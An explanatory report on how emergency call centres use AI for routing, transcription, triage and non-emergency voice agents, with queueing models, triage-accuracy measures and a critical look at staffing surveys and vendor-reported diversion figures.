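# AI in emergency call centres: locating callers, judging urgency and routing calls

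## What happens between dialling 911 and a unit being sent, and where does AI come in?

Emergency call centres answer calls to 911 in the United States, 112 in the European Union and 999 or 112 in the United Kingdom. Their staff find out where the caller is and what is wrong, decide how urgent it is, and send police, firefighters or an ambulance if needed. American staff answer about 240 million 911 calls a year, according to McDowell News' *Emergency assistance*. The British total for 2024 was 37.7 million, according to the government's guidance page *999 and 112*. The official American terms for such a centre are public safety answering point (PSAP) and emergency communications center (ECC).

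Emergency call centres have adopted AI piecemeal. Software now answers some routine calls, transcribes speech, translates, helps locate callers, warns staff that a call may be serious, and scores calls after they end. Each tool is used at one step of a much older routine, and the harm it can do depends largely on which step.

### The path of one call

Suppose a woman in Clark County, Washington, dials 911 from her mobile phone because her father has collapsed. The telephone network must first choose a call centre. In the older network, described in *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2026), an order from the FCC, the US communications regulator, the phone company passes the call to a switch called the selective router. The router compares the caller's location with a table of the areas that local centres serve. This works well for landlines, because a database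 pairs each number with a street address. Mobile calls are harder to route. A call made near the Columbia River can go through a tower in Portland, across the state line, and briefly reach the wrong centre, according to *What Happens When You Call 911* from CRESA, the county's 911 agency.

A call-taker at the right centre answers the call. Under a standard set by NENA, the professional association for 911, centres must answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds and should answer 95% within 20, according to Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards*.

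The call-taker asks for the location first, even if a position is already on the screen. According to Dauphin County's *What Happens When I call 911?*, mobile phones account for over 80% of 911 calls in the Pennsylvania county, and staff must verify the location regardless of what the screen shows or what kind of phone the caller has.

The call-taker then asks about the father. In Clark County, the questions come from the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), a commercial protocol that call-takers read aloud. The answers determine who goes, how many units are sent, how fast they respond, and what the crew should know before it arrives. *The accuracy of medical dispatch* (Bohm and Kurland, 2018) contrasts this with criteria-based dispatch, which is common in the Nordic countries and elsewhere in Europe. Call-takers using that system also have to match the call to a complaint on a list,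 but they rely on experience to run the interview. Many American centres have no script for some kinds of call. *Emergency Communications Center Operations*, a chapter from Transform911, a project on reforming 911, describes practices that vary between centres. It also cites research on lawsuits against call centres, which found that most of the centres involved lacked a standard protocol for dispatching.

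The answers produce a code, which has a priority attached. RCEMLearning's *Emergency Operations Centre*, a training page for emergency doctors, gives the example of 06E01, which means "breathing problems, ineffective breathing" in the version of MPDS that many British ambulance services use. The system for police calls is less rigid. According to the City of Arlington's *What happens when you call 911?*, software in the Texas city sets a priority from the type of call, such as burglary or shooting, and further details can change it.

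Transform911 reports that different call-takers give the same kind of call different priorities. It also cites an analysis of more than 500,000 calls in which most codes were right and "unknown trouble" was the category most often wrong. Software trained on old incident records therefore learns from codes that are inconsistent and sometimes wrong.

The software in Arlington is computer-aided dispatch (CAD), which holds the incident record and recommends which units to send. According to Motorola Solutions (2024), which sells such systems, a dispatcher, usually a second person, uses it to find the closest units. The dispatcher then alerts a crew by radio or through the computer in its vehicle. In Clark County this happens while the call-taker is still asking questions, so the questions do not delay the ambulance. The call-taker stays on the line and talks the daughter through chest compressions.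 CAD keeps tracking the units and notifies the dispatcher if a police officer is silent for longer than a preset time, according to *Public Safety Dispatch Centers 102*, a guide from Zetron, another vendor.

Many calls never reach a dispatcher. In one study that Transform911 cites, call-takers settled half of the calls themselves, by giving information or referring the caller to another service.

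### The two queues

Most American centres also have an ordinary telephone number for matters that need no urgent response, such as a barking dog, a stolen bicycle or a request for a police report. This non-emergency line can be busier than 911. In 2023, Hays County, Texas, had 71,882 calls to 911 and 117,561 to the administrative and non-emergency number, according to its *CECC* statistics.

The same people often answer both 911 and non-emergency calls. A complaint about an abandoned car may still end with a patrol car going out, so it needs the same incident record and the same radio, and a small centre has little reason to keep separate staff for it. Klamath 9-1-1's *Center Call Stats* describes such a centre in Oregon, which takes every 911 call from two counties, answers numerous seven-digit numbers, and does nearly all the dispatching for police, fire and ambulance. When a call-taker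 is busy with a noise complaint, one fewer person is free to take a call about a cardiac arrest. The main argument for having AI answer non-emergency calls is that it would relieve this pressure.

Callers do not reliably separate emergencies from other problems. The head of Washington DC's 911 call centre told FOX 5 DC that about a quarter of the 1.2 million calls it received in one year were not true emergencies (*DC dispatchers handled 1.2 million 911 calls last year*). It is more dangerous when someone with an emergency calls a non-emergency line. McDowell News describes a power cut during which hundreds of people rang such a line, including one whose lifesaving medical device had stopped working. The person or system answering a non-emergency line has to be able to recognise a call like that as an emergency.

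### What Next Generation 911 changes

Next Generation 911 (NG911) replaces the old telephone circuits with an internet-based network. Phone companies deliver calls to an emergency services network that may cover a whole region or state. There, according to the FCC order, one program checks the caller's address against a digital map, and another finds the centre whose boundaries contain that address. A routing engine then applies rules that the authorities have written in advance, which can redirect a call according to its priority, the time of day or how busy a centre is. These steps rely on look-ups and fixed rules, so they don't require AI.

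The bigger change for AI is that the new networks can carry text messages, photographs and video, a capability described in States Newsroom's *FCC adopts new rules as states transition to Next Generation 911* (2026). Transform911 expects this material to make calls longer, since somebody has to look at it and judge whether it is genuine. That gives centres another reason to want software that sorts and summarises.

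The move is far from finished. Federal guidance, *Facilitating Implementation of NG911 Services*, divides it into two phases. In the first, phone companies must deliver 911 calls in internet format. In the second, they must also send the caller's location in a standard digital form and keep a server that verifies it. By June 2026, according to the FCC, 911 authorities had made more than 190 requests for the first phase and one for the second, covering over 2,200 centres in all or part of 28 states. Many networks are hybrids for now, and a call that arrives over the internet may still depend on the old router and address database.

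### How 112 and 999 differ

In much of Europe, the first person to answer does not handle the emergency. The European Emergency Number Association's *Emergency call handling service chain description* sorts national systems into five models. Britain and Ireland filter calls first. An agent of the telecoms company BT asks "emergency, which service?" and transfers the call to one of 142 local control rooms. Police take 52% of these calls and ambulance services 45%. After the transfer, a caller who needs an ambulance reaches a call assessor with a set list of questions, as West Midlands Ambulance Service's *What happens when you call 999* explains. In London, a paramedic, nurse or doctor may then ring back to assess a less urgent patient in more detail, according to London Ambulance Service's *Clinical telephone assessment after calling 999*.

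In Romania the first centre questions the caller fully and passes the case to all the services it needs at once. Finland comes closest to the American pattern, with one centre that takes calls and dispatches units. In France, Germany and Austria the emergency services run the answering centres themselves and forward calls to one another. Some Spanish regions combine a general 112 centre with separate numbers for each service.

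Countries also differ in who asks the medical questions. Copenhagen's medical dispatchers are nurses (70%) and paramedics (30%) with six weeks of extra training, according to *Description of call handling in emergency medical dispatch centres in Scandinavia*; in Stockholm in 2016, only a fifth of the staff were nurses. Danish callers reach these clinicians after a first centre has answered the 112 call. The Danish ambulance study *Is non-conveyance solo-ambulances a useful mean to meet the increasing demand* describes how the clinicians use the Danish Index, a guide with 37 categories of complaint and urgency levels from A to E, while separate "technical dispatchers" manage the vehicles. In Norway, nurses and paramedics directly answer calls to a separate medical number, 113. A call to 113 does not automatically bring an ambulance, according to the Norwegian interview study *Calling for help*.

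These differences limit how far a result from one country applies in another. In Copenhagen, an on-screen alert reaches a clinician who can follow up with whatever question seems best, while in Clark County it would reach a call-taker who is partway through a script.

### Where AI enters

A March 2025 overview from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, places AI at almost every step from the 911 call to dispatch. The tools can be grouped by who receives their output: the caller, the staff during the call, or a supervisor afterwards.

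**AI that talks to the caller.** A voice agent is software that holds a spoken conversation and either completes the call or transfers it. Voice agents work mostly on the non-emergency line, and McDowell News reports that AI answers 911 calls only in rare circumstances. One is when many people call at once about the same event. April Heinze of NENA says centres are experimenting with a system that temporarily answers every 911 call from the area of a large crash or wildfire. It asks whether the caller is reporting that event, knows something new about it, or has a different emergency. Heinze also believes that people reporting an emergency should hear a human voice.

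New Orleans has gone further than most cities by using AI to answer some 911 calls. *911 gets an AI assist* (Poltorak, 2026) describes a burst of publicity about this in July 2026 but notes that the practice was not new. Two years earlier, the centre's director had explained in *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a set of case studies from the US telecoms agency NTIA, that AI triages calls when every call-taker is busy, particularly calls from around a known incident.

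The danger in this group is that staff don't hear a call unless the software passes it on. A driver who has a heart attack in the traffic jam behind a crash is calling from the same place as the hundreds of people reporting the crash, so the software could treat the call as another crash report.

**AI that advises staff during the call** can provide live transcripts, translation, keyword alerts, prompts about urgency and drafts of the incident record. Software that refines a mobile caller's position belongs in this group when it updates the call-taker's map, but it can also act earlier and change which centre receives the call. McDowell News reports that in Sumter County, Florida, a Motorola system transcribes and summarises every 911 call and flags words such as "shooting", so that a dispatcher can send a unit while the call-taker is still asking questions.

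A call-taker can correct this software's mistakes, but only if they notice them. They may miss a wrong street name in a transcript. False alarms take up attention, and the absence of an alert may reassure a call-taker who was right to be worried. Testing the software on recordings therefore isn't enough, because the outcome also depends on what staff do with its advice. Translation belongs partly in the first group. English text on a screen advises the call-taker, but a two-way system also translates for the caller, who can't easily check the result.

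**Some AI reviews calls after they end.** Centres record their calls, and Transform911 notes that NENA and its sister association APCO recommend that supervisors check a random sample of at least 2%. Software can check far more. *Milwaukee Infusing AI Into 911 Emergency Calls* (Jannene, 2026) reports that the city uses it to train and evaluate its 911 operators. A mistake at this stage cannot delay an ambulance, but it can lead to an unfair assessment of an employee or teach the whole centre a bad habit. Some quality-assurance products also work during calls, so they belong with the tools that advise staff. CISA describes one in Hamilton County, Tennessee, that alerts supervisors to critical incidents while the caller is still on the line.

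### Measuring whether a call was judged correctly

Researchers score people and software on the same few measures. The table shows 1,000 invented calls. For each one, a person or a program rated the call as urgent or not, and an ambulance crew then saw the patient.

| | Crew finds it urgent | Crew finds it not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated urgent | 90 | 270 | 360 |
| Rated not urgent | 10 | 630 | 640 |
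| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the rater catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the rater does not rate as urgent, here 630 of 900, or 70%. Positive predictive value is the share of "urgent" ratings that are correct, here 90 of 360, or 25%.

The last figure is lower than the other two because urgent cases are rare here. If 500 of the 1,000 patients were urgent, a rater with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 450 of them and 150 non-urgent patients, and the positive predictive value would be 75%. So a tool can have a high positive predictive value in a study with many emergencies and still produce mostly false alarms on an ordinary shift.

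Under-triage means rating a call as less urgent than it turns out to be, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent. In the table, 10 calls are under-triaged and 270 over-triaged. Studies divide these counts by different totals, and their rates are comparable only if they use the same kind of total. *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* (Dami et al., 2015) reports that at a Swiss centre without AI, 78% of the calls rated urgent were over-triaged and 4.6% of the calls rated not urgent were under-triaged. The same method gives 75% and 1.6% for the table. A London helicopter study in Bohm and Kurland's review reports 19.7% under-triage and 80.2% sensitivity. These add up to about 100%, so its under-triage rate is the share of real cases missed. By that method, the table's under-triage rate is 10%.

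Dispatch systems are designed to err towards over-triage, since sending an ambulance unnecessarily usually does less harm than missing a heart attack. Over-triage still ties up ambulances and, as Bohm and Kurland point out, raises the risk of injury to crews. There is no agreed limit for it in medical dispatch. The American College of Surgeons recommends 5–10% under-triage and 30–50% over-triage for trauma care in the field, and Dami and colleagues cite these figures because call centres have no equivalent.

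All these measures also depend on who decides what the patient really had. Some studies use the hospital's diagnosis. Others, including the Swedish *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers*, use the ambulance crew's first assessment. Dami and colleagues prefer the crew's assessment because a patient treated on the way may look much better on arrival, and a correct urgent rating would then count as a false alarm.

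## How short-staffed are call centres, and how many now use AI?

In 2025, about three-quarters of the 911 staff who answered a national survey said their centre had open positions. Most evidence on American staffing comes from surveys like this one, run by professional associations, often with a company that sells software to the centres. The two best-known figures are older, and both are easy to misread.

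### The staffing figures

The claim that a quarter of 911 posts are vacant comes from *America's 911 Workforce Is in Crisis* (2023), but the figure is closer to a turnover rate. The International Academies of Emergency Dispatch (IAED), which maintains the MPDS script, and the National Association of State 911 Administrators (NASNA) collected 774 responses from 48 states in early 2023, covering 2019 to 2022. They calculated an average vacancy rate of about 25% by dividing the number of employees who left each year by the number of authorised posts. By this method, a centre with 20 posts that loses five people and replaces them all has a vacancy rate of 25%, even if it ends the year with no vacancies.

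Other results from the same survey are mixed. About 36% of centres had fewer posts filled in 2022 than in 2019, and 27% saw no change. In a separate comparison of employees with vacancies, the share of vacant posts fell by 6.7% over the period. Conditions also varied widely between centres. One agency reported a rate of 83%, while another respondent wrote that their centre had been well staffed for ten years.

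The second figure, that 82% of centres are understaffed, comes from NENA and Carbyne's *Pulse of 9-1-1* (2023). Carbyne sells call-handling software to 911 centres. The nearly 850 responses, from May and June 2023, came from individuals, so several colleagues at one large centre could all have answered. Summaries soon left out that detail, including the U.S. Fire Administration's *New Survey of Emergency Communications Center Personnel Offers Insight* (2023), which gives the result as 82% "of centers". The result also depended on the wording of the question, as 82% of respondents ticked understaffing in a list of problems, but more than 88% said yes when asked directly whether their centre struggled with staffing shortages.

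Later editions suggest that the shortage is easing. In 2024, 82% of respondents said their centres struggled with shortages, down from 88%, according to Route Fifty's *911 call centers cope with more calls, fewer workers* (2024). In the 2025 edition, which had 1,379 respondents, 74% of centres had open positions, down from 82%, according to Carbyne's *Third Annual Pulse of 911 Report Finds Burnout, Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2025). Having open positions is a looser test than struggling with shortages, because a centre with one vacancy among 200 posts counts the same as one with half its posts empty.

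Burnout replaced hiring as the top workforce concern in 2025. Nearly 70% of call-takers reported stress before every shift, and 22% of new hires failed to complete their training. At that rate, a centre has to hire about 13 people to fill ten posts. Shortages also lead to more resignations. In the IAED and NASNA survey, 71% of centres covered gaps with mandatory overtime, and a fifth listed overtime among the reasons people had quit.

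Evidence from 2026 is less precise. In August, Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) described many centres as short-staffed. *New report finds public safety agencies are adopting AI* (2026), by the software vendor PowerDMS, also reports persistent shortages, but its sample is of nearly 2,000 public safety workers in general.

### What one absent call-taker does to the queue

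Losing a single call-taker can lengthen waits far more than most people would expect. Call-centre planners usually estimate the effect with the Erlang C formula, which assumes that calls arrive at random around a steady average rate, call lengths vary at random, callers wait in a single queue, and nobody hangs up before being answered.

Take a centre with six call-takers that receives 90 calls an hour, each lasting three minutes on average. That is 270 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 4.5 people constantly busy. If A is this load and N is the number of call-takers, the probability that a caller has to wait is

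C = X / (S + X)

where X = (A^N / N!) × N / (N − A), and S = 1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(N−1)/(N−1)!

Here X is 46.1 and S is 63.3, so C is 0.42. In other words, 42% of callers find everyone busy. If the average call lasts h seconds, the share of callers who get an answer within t seconds is

1 − C × e^(−(N − A) × t / h)

If calls take an average of 180 seconds to handle, 63% would be answered within 15 seconds. The NENA standard is 90%. The table shows how the percentage answered within 15 seconds changes with the number of staff or calls.

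| Calls per hour | Call-takers | Callers who have to wait | Answered within 15 seconds | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6 | 42% | 63% | 51 seconds |
| 90 | 5 | 76% | 27% | about 4½ minutes |
| 90 | 8 | 10% | 92% | 5 seconds |
| 60 | 6 | 10% | 92% | 6 seconds |
| 60 | 5 | 24% | 80% | 21 seconds |

If one of the six call-takers is off sick, the average wait becomes five times as long, because the remaining five are busy 90% of the time and have little time to clear a queue. With all six at work and a voice agent taking a third of the calls, they meet the 15-second standard comfortably. Without the voice agent, the centre would need two more people on shift to get the same result. This calculation supports using AI on non-emergency lines.

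The formula leaves out several things, including the priority given to 911 calls. These calls usually go to the front of the queue, and the NENA standard applies only to them. Suppose 30 of the 90 calls are 911 calls, which is plausible because 63% of respondents to the 2025 survey put the non-emergency share between 50% and 80%. If call-takers finish their current call and then take any waiting 911 call first, six call-takers answer 71% of 911 calls within 15 seconds, and five answer 43%. If they can put a non-emergency caller on hold to take a 911 call, they answer nearly every 911 call immediately, and non-emergency callers do almost all the waiting.

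A centre can therefore answer 911 calls quickly without being well staffed. Many centres answer quickly. The 11 centres in King County, Washington, answered about 95–98% of 911 calls within 15 and 20 seconds in the year to September 2026, according to King County's *911 Call Statistics*. Such figures do not show how much overtime a centre needed or how long callers waited on the non-emergency line.

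Diverting a third of all calls is also optimistic, because in this example it would mean diverting half of the 60 non-emergency calls. NTIA's *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025) cites reductions in non-emergency calls of up to 40% at one centre and 36% on average at another. In the example, a 40% reduction would remove 24 calls an hour, and 89% would be answered within 15 seconds.

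Some diverted calls return to a call-taker because the software misunderstands the caller or the caller asks for a person. If ten of the 30 diverted calls return, the six call-takers answer 86% of their calls within 15 seconds, and those ten callers have already spent time talking to the software. The calls that stay diverted are probably easier than the rest. If the 30 diverted calls would have taken two minutes each, the other 60 average three and a half minutes, and call-takers answer 85% within 15 seconds even if no diverted calls return. Voice agents can still shorten the queue considerably under these assumptions, but a centre that plans its shifts around the 92% figure is likely to miss the standard.

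### How many centres use AI

In 2025, few centres had software to divert calls in this way. According to EMS1's *AI seen as lifeline as 911 centers report rising burnout* (2025), the same staff answered emergency and non-emergency calls at 79% of centres in the NENA and Carbyne survey, and only 4% of centres used automated screening.

Other tools were more common in the same survey. One in four used live transcription, 19% used AI translation, and 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants, according to *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* (Elichai, 2025). Elichai, Carbyne's chief executive, presents these as shares of respondents who had already adopted AI. If that is right, the shares among all respondents were lower. Another 42% were not using AI but were interested in it.

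The same figure appeared in December 2026 with a different meaning. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports on a poll of 740 emergency communications professionals in which 42% of centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. Because this total includes centres that are still deciding whether to buy a tool, it is best read as an upper limit on the share that routinely use AI.

A day later, SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) covered research by APCO and RapidSOS, a company that supplies AI and caller data to 911 centres. Both articles list transcription, non-emergency calls and translation as the priorities, so they probably describe the same survey. If so, about a quarter of centres were "exploring" AI without yet piloting or formally evaluating it, and the two-thirds figure is a majority only because it includes them.

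PowerDMS found that some public safety agencies were starting to use AI without consistent policies or training. The company sells policy and training software, so it has an interest in that finding.

### Who sells the tools

Some of the companies selling AI to call centres already supply much of their other equipment. In June 2026, Motorola Solutions, whose dispatch software many centres use, announced AI agents for live translation and for giving responders information before dispatch (Motorola Solutions, 2026). The market described in *Reimagining 911* (Peluso, 2026) also includes Axon, best known for Tasers and police body cameras, and two younger companies, Carbyne and Hyper. Hyper specialises in voice agents for non-emergency calls.

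The market is consolidating. In late 2025 Axon announced that it had agreed to buy Carbyne. RapidSOS has instead partnered with AT&T, and since April 2026 centres on AT&T's Next Generation 911 network have been able to get RapidSOS's HARMONY AI product through that network (RapidSOS, 2026). For a small centre without technical staff, buying AI from an existing supplier is much easier than running a separate procurement. It also makes the supplier harder to replace, and NTIA lists vendor lock-in among the main obstacles to good deployments, along with rigid procurement rules and the lack of national standards.

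The professional associations have close ties to these companies. NENA runs its annual survey with Carbyne, and APCO worked with RapidSOS on the 2026 research. According to APCO International's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications*, APCO is also writing a standard for AI in call centres and has partnered with the industry group iCERT to study how public safety agencies adopt AI. The associations can reach far more call-takers than an outside researcher could, so their surveys are still useful. But a sponsor that sells AI gains more from asking whether technology could ease shortages than from asking whether higher pay would work better.

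### Relief for staff, or a reason not to hire?

NTIA argues that AI reduces burnout among call-takers by taking over repetitive tasks. Its evidence is a symposium, four site visits and 14 interviews with 911 leaders. These are a reasonable way to learn how managers use the tools, but they cannot show that the tools reduced burnout. Elichai argues that, with AI's help, centres could accept applicants with fewer skills and train them faster.

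In the 2023 survey, managers and directors were more optimistic than other employees that technology would make shortages easier to manage. Some respondents hoped that it would cut unnecessary calls or let them work from home. Others thought that it didn't address the causes of shortages. One wrote that technology "doesn't find people that qualify", and another that the main problems were stress and pay. By 2025, 76% of respondents thought that technology could help with shortages, and 86% were at least somewhat comfortable with AI assisting in call-taking.

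The reasons people leave give the sceptics some support. In the IAED and NASNA survey, 46% of respondents cited working hours, 44% better opportunities elsewhere, 33% pay and 30% stress. AI can't raise wages or abolish night shifts, but it might reduce forced overtime, which would help with both hours and stress. Some 70% of respondents said their centre would have enough staff if it could fill its authorised posts. Among the rest, 84% blamed rising call volumes, which diverting calls would directly address. This suggests AI would be most useful at their centres.

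Diverting calls could raise or lower call-takers' stress. In the queueing example, diverting a third of the calls cuts the share of each hour that the six call-takers each spend on the phone from 75% to 50%. Each still takes five 911 calls an hour, but these now make up half of their work instead of a third. Whether call-takers find this easier probably depends on whether they can use the extra time as a break.

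A city could use savings from AI to leave a post empty. Respondents to the December 2026 survey broadly agreed that AI would never replace human public safety workers, but a centre can still shrink if it stops filling vacancies. The surveys polled individual employees and managers, so they do not show the unions' position on this.

In the example, a centre that diverts a third of its calls and then cuts one of its six call-takers answers 80% within 15 seconds. That is up from 63%, so the city could call the project a success, even though the centre still misses the standard. But when the voice agent fails, all 90 calls an hour go to the remaining five call-takers, who answer 27% within 15 seconds. Centres have good reason to plan for such failures, since 88% had some kind of technology outage in the year before the 2025 survey.

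## When does an AI voice answer the call, and how well does it do?

Voice agents answer non-emergency lines in a growing number of American centres, and in New Orleans one also answers certain 911 calls. Centres and vendors say the software handles between a fifth and nearly all of the calls it takes, but these figures count different things. There is very little published evidence on how often a voice agent fails to notice an emergency.

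### How a voice agent handles a call

A phone menu makes callers choose from a numbered list. Software that listens for keywords lets them describe the problem aloud, but it easily misinterprets what they say. The San Diego County Sheriff's Office tried a keyword system that mistook "fireworks" for "fire", according to Motorola Solutions' *How SDSO is using AI to deflect 71% of non-emergency calls*, which promotes the product that replaced it.

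Kane's *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* describes how Arlington County, Virginia, put Amazon's software on its non-emergency line in spring 2023 and first used it to find out why people were calling. For about 30 days, the software told anyone with an emergency to hang up and dial 911, and recorded the reasons other callers gave. Staff grouped phrases that meant the same thing and wrote a short script for each group. The first script dealt with storm damage, after a windstorm caused a surge in calls about fallen trees and power cuts.

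When a caller's words match a group, the software asks whether the call is about a particular event, such as a storm. If the caller says no, the call goes to a call-taker. If the caller says yes, the software can text them a link to an online form, then thank them and end the call. Callers can opt out at several points and join the queue for a person.

Newer agents use a language model, so they don't need a list of expected phrases. Speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, the model uses that text and the centre's instructions to pick the next question or action, and a synthetic voice speaks the reply. If someone reports a loose dog, for example, the model might be instructed to ask where the dog is and whether it has bitten anyone. If it has, the agent would transfer the call to a call-taker. Otherwise, it could text the caller a link. In *Have a non-emergency?*, Norcross (2026)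 tested the agent on the police line in Salem, Oregon, by reporting a stray dog, and received the promised text.

Centres also adapt the software to local speech. *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI* (Figueroa, 2026) reports that San Diego's agent recognises "IB" as Imperial Beach. It also recognises neighbourhoods outside the sheriff's area, because many callers have rung the wrong agency. According to Motorola Solutions, some of them used to wait on hold for 20 minutes before finding out they had the wrong agency.

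Some agents do more than give out information. AVA, from the Seattle start-up Aurelian, can file a report directly in the dispatch software, according to Gadget Review's *AI Is Already Answering Your 911 Calls for Help*. In Volusia County, Florida, AVA asks the questions a call-taker would ask, and staff then read the answers and add a comment, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Volusia County using AI to help with non-emergency calls*. These calls still take some staff time, even though no call-taker speaks to the caller.

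In Salem, the AI agent transfers a call to a person if the caller says "dispatcher" three times or if it detects a gunshot in the background. In Kalamazoo County, Michigan, the agent transfers a call immediately if it can't determine what the caller needs or classifies the call as an emergency, according to Gov1's *Mich. communications center introduces AI 'dispatcher' to answer some calls*. Callers in San Diego can ask for a dispatcher but then have to wait in a queue. Calls that the software can't classify go into the same queue, so an emergency among them would reach a person late.

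Brian Carrara, the assistant fire chief who spoke for the Salem centre, told Norcross that the agent can also detect anxiety in a caller's voice. The centre does not appear to have published a test of this. Even if the agent can do so, that won't help a man who calmly mentions that his indigestion has spread to his left arm. In that case, the agent has to transcribe his words correctly and ask the right follow-up question.

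### What counts as a diverted call

When a call ends without reaching a call-taker, the caller may have resolved their problem, given up, or redialled a minute later, perhaps on 911. Arlington's software sends a link and ends the call, so its log looks the same whether or not the caller opens the link.

Suppose a voice agent answers 100 calls and 40 of them end with the agent. Of those 40 callers, 28 got what they needed, five gave up, and seven rang back and spoke to a call-taker. The logged diversion rate is 40%, but the agent solved only 28 callers' problems and reduced call-takers' workload by 33 calls.

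A centre can avoid counting redials as successes by comparing the number of calls that reach its staff with the number in the same months of an earlier year. A caller who rings back and gets through then counts as a call to staff. But the comparison also reflects every other change in demand, such as a mild storm season or a new online reporting form.

Some widely repeated figures count calls without showing how many the AI resolved. CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026) reports that the AI agent AVA handled more than 35,000 calls "within just months" in Lake County, Indiana. The centre answers more than 670,000 calls a year, according to Lake County Emergency Communications, so 35,000 is about 19 days' worth. "Handled" may include calls that AVA passed to a person. For La Crosse County, Wisconsin, the vendor Aurelian reports over 14,000 calls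 in the first 70 days and says its software resolved 67% of them.

The table lists the main deployments. The figures come from the centres or their suppliers, sometimes through a reporter or a federal agency, and no outside researcher appears to have checked them.

| Centre | Live since | Reported result | Where the figure comes from | Earlier period for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffcom 911, Colorado | December 2022 | 40% fewer administrative calls at first, then 33% | Centre, through NTIA | Previous year |
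| Arlington County, Virginia | Spring 2023 | 22,167 fewer administrative calls in six months | County (Kane) | First half of 2022 |
| Monterey County, California | February 2024 | 30% of the agent's calls in April 2024; later 36% on average | Centre, through NTIA | None given |
| La Crosse County, Wisconsin | May 2025 | 67% of 14,000 calls | Aurelian | None |
| San Diego County Sheriff, California | Early 2026 | Almost 20% after a week; later 71% | Sheriff's office (Figueroa); Motorola Solutions | None for diversion; one day for hold time |
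| Salem, Oregon | Spring 2026 | 60.7% after about a month | Centre (Norcross) | None |
| Lake County, Indiana | Some months before October 2026 | More than 35,000 calls | CBS News | None |

### How far to trust the figures

The best-known figure, Jeffcom's reduction of "up to 40%" in administrative calls, describes the start of the project. According to the full text of NTIA's white paper, these calls initially fell by 40% from the year before, and the reduction then settled at 33%. In CISA's *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), 40% is instead the share of administrative calls that the assistant was "processing", which may include calls it did not finish. The centre replaced its 2022 software with a more conversational agent in December 2025, according to Jeffcom 911's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). That report counts 207,955 non-emergency calls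 for the year but gives no diversion rate, so the published percentages all describe the old software.

In April 2024, Monterey County's AI agent received 9,635 calls and resolved 2,920 without a call-taker, the centre's director told NTIA. That is 30% of the calls the agent received, but only about 8% of the centre's non-emergency calls if April was a typical month. The centre answered 431,557 non-emergency calls in the last full year before the launch, or about 36,000 a month, according to County of Monterey statistics. The agent's share may be low because it covered only some of the centre's phone numbers, or because the annual total includes calls from police and hospitals. Non-emergency calls had already fallen by 13% in two years without any AI, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the software's effect.

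A week after the launch in San Diego, the sheriff's office said that the agent had diverted almost 20% of non-emergency calls from 911 dispatchers. Motorola Solutions later reported a "deflection rate" of 71%. The agent may have improved, since the vendor says it repeatedly found types of call that the software was transferring unnecessarily and wrote new procedures for them. The two figures may also measure different things. The sheriff's office was setting up a team of ten people to answer non-emergency calls from home, and expected nearly half of the calls to bypass 911 dispatchers once the team started. If the 71% includes calls that the agent sends to this team, people still answer some of the calls it counts.

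The home-based jobs pay less than certified 911 dispatcher jobs and fill ten of the office's 17 vacancies. San Diego is using AI alongside these workers, so it will be hard to tell how much of any later improvement is due to the software.

Arlington has the most informative comparison, because Kane counts calls that reached the centre before and after. Calls fell by 22,167 between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024, about 17% of half a year's administrative calls at the 2022 rate. The AI does not account for the whole drop, because the county also hired a contractor to handle notices of towed cars, which had accounted for 19,318 calls in 2022. Kane also reports 285 redirected calls a day from May 2024 to February 2025, or about 52,000 in six months, which is more than twice the earlier drop. The periods differ and the county kept adding scripts, but the gap is a reason not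 to assume that each redirected call means one fewer for staff to answer.

Arlington's remaining calls also became shorter, from 129.3 to 105.2 seconds on average in the first quarter of use, and the county put the total saving at about nine hours of staff time a day, according to StateTech (2025). In the queueing example, the remaining calls are longer on average because the software takes the easier ones. Arlington's may have become shorter because reports of towed cars and fire-alarm tests, which involve number plates and addresses, had taken longer than the average call.

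The highest percentages warrant the most caution. In Volusia County, officials credit AVA with resolving 98.5% of "non-emergency reports". A figure near 100% is almost guaranteed if the software classes a call as a non-emergency report only after establishing that it can take the report. Before its own launch, SECOMM, a centre in Washington state, told residents in *Aurelian Call Assistant* that software handled about 74% of non-emergency calls at "similar agencies", a figure that does not cover SECOMM's own callers.

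Fairfax County, Virginia, tested an AI agent on its non-emergency line on 19 August 2025. The agent worked in English and Spanish and handled only matters that needed no police, fire or ambulance response. In 2024, a little over 30% of calls to that line were simple questions or requests for information. An agent that only answers questions can hardly divert more than that share, which is close to Monterey's early result. To reach 60% or 70%, an agent also has to take reports of thefts and damage, which Fairfax planned for a second phase. The county does not appear to have published results from either phase.

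### Waiting times and costs

Voice agents answer at once, so callers have no initial wait. Kitsap County, Washington, has a dedicated AVA line with no hold time, according to Gadget Review. Neither Kitsap nor nearby Snohomish County appears to have published a diversion rate. In Salem, non-emergency callers waited up to 25 minutes before the trial, but Carrara gave no later figure.

On one Tuesday soon after the launch in San Diego, callers whom the agent passed to dispatchers waited 128 seconds on average, 39% less than the 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier. That drop is in line with what the queueing example in the previous section would predict from diverting a modest share of calls. But a single day proves little, since one extra dispatcher on shift could have had the same effect.

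The software costs little compared with a salary. Monterey paid $1,000 a month or less, or at most 34 cents for each call its agent resolved in April 2024. San Diego paid about $50,000 to set up its system and pays $150,000 a year to run it. With nearly 400,000 non-emergency calls a year and a diversion rate of 20%, running it costs about $1.90 per diverted call. At these prices, a centre can justify an agent even if the true diversion rate is half the advertised rate.

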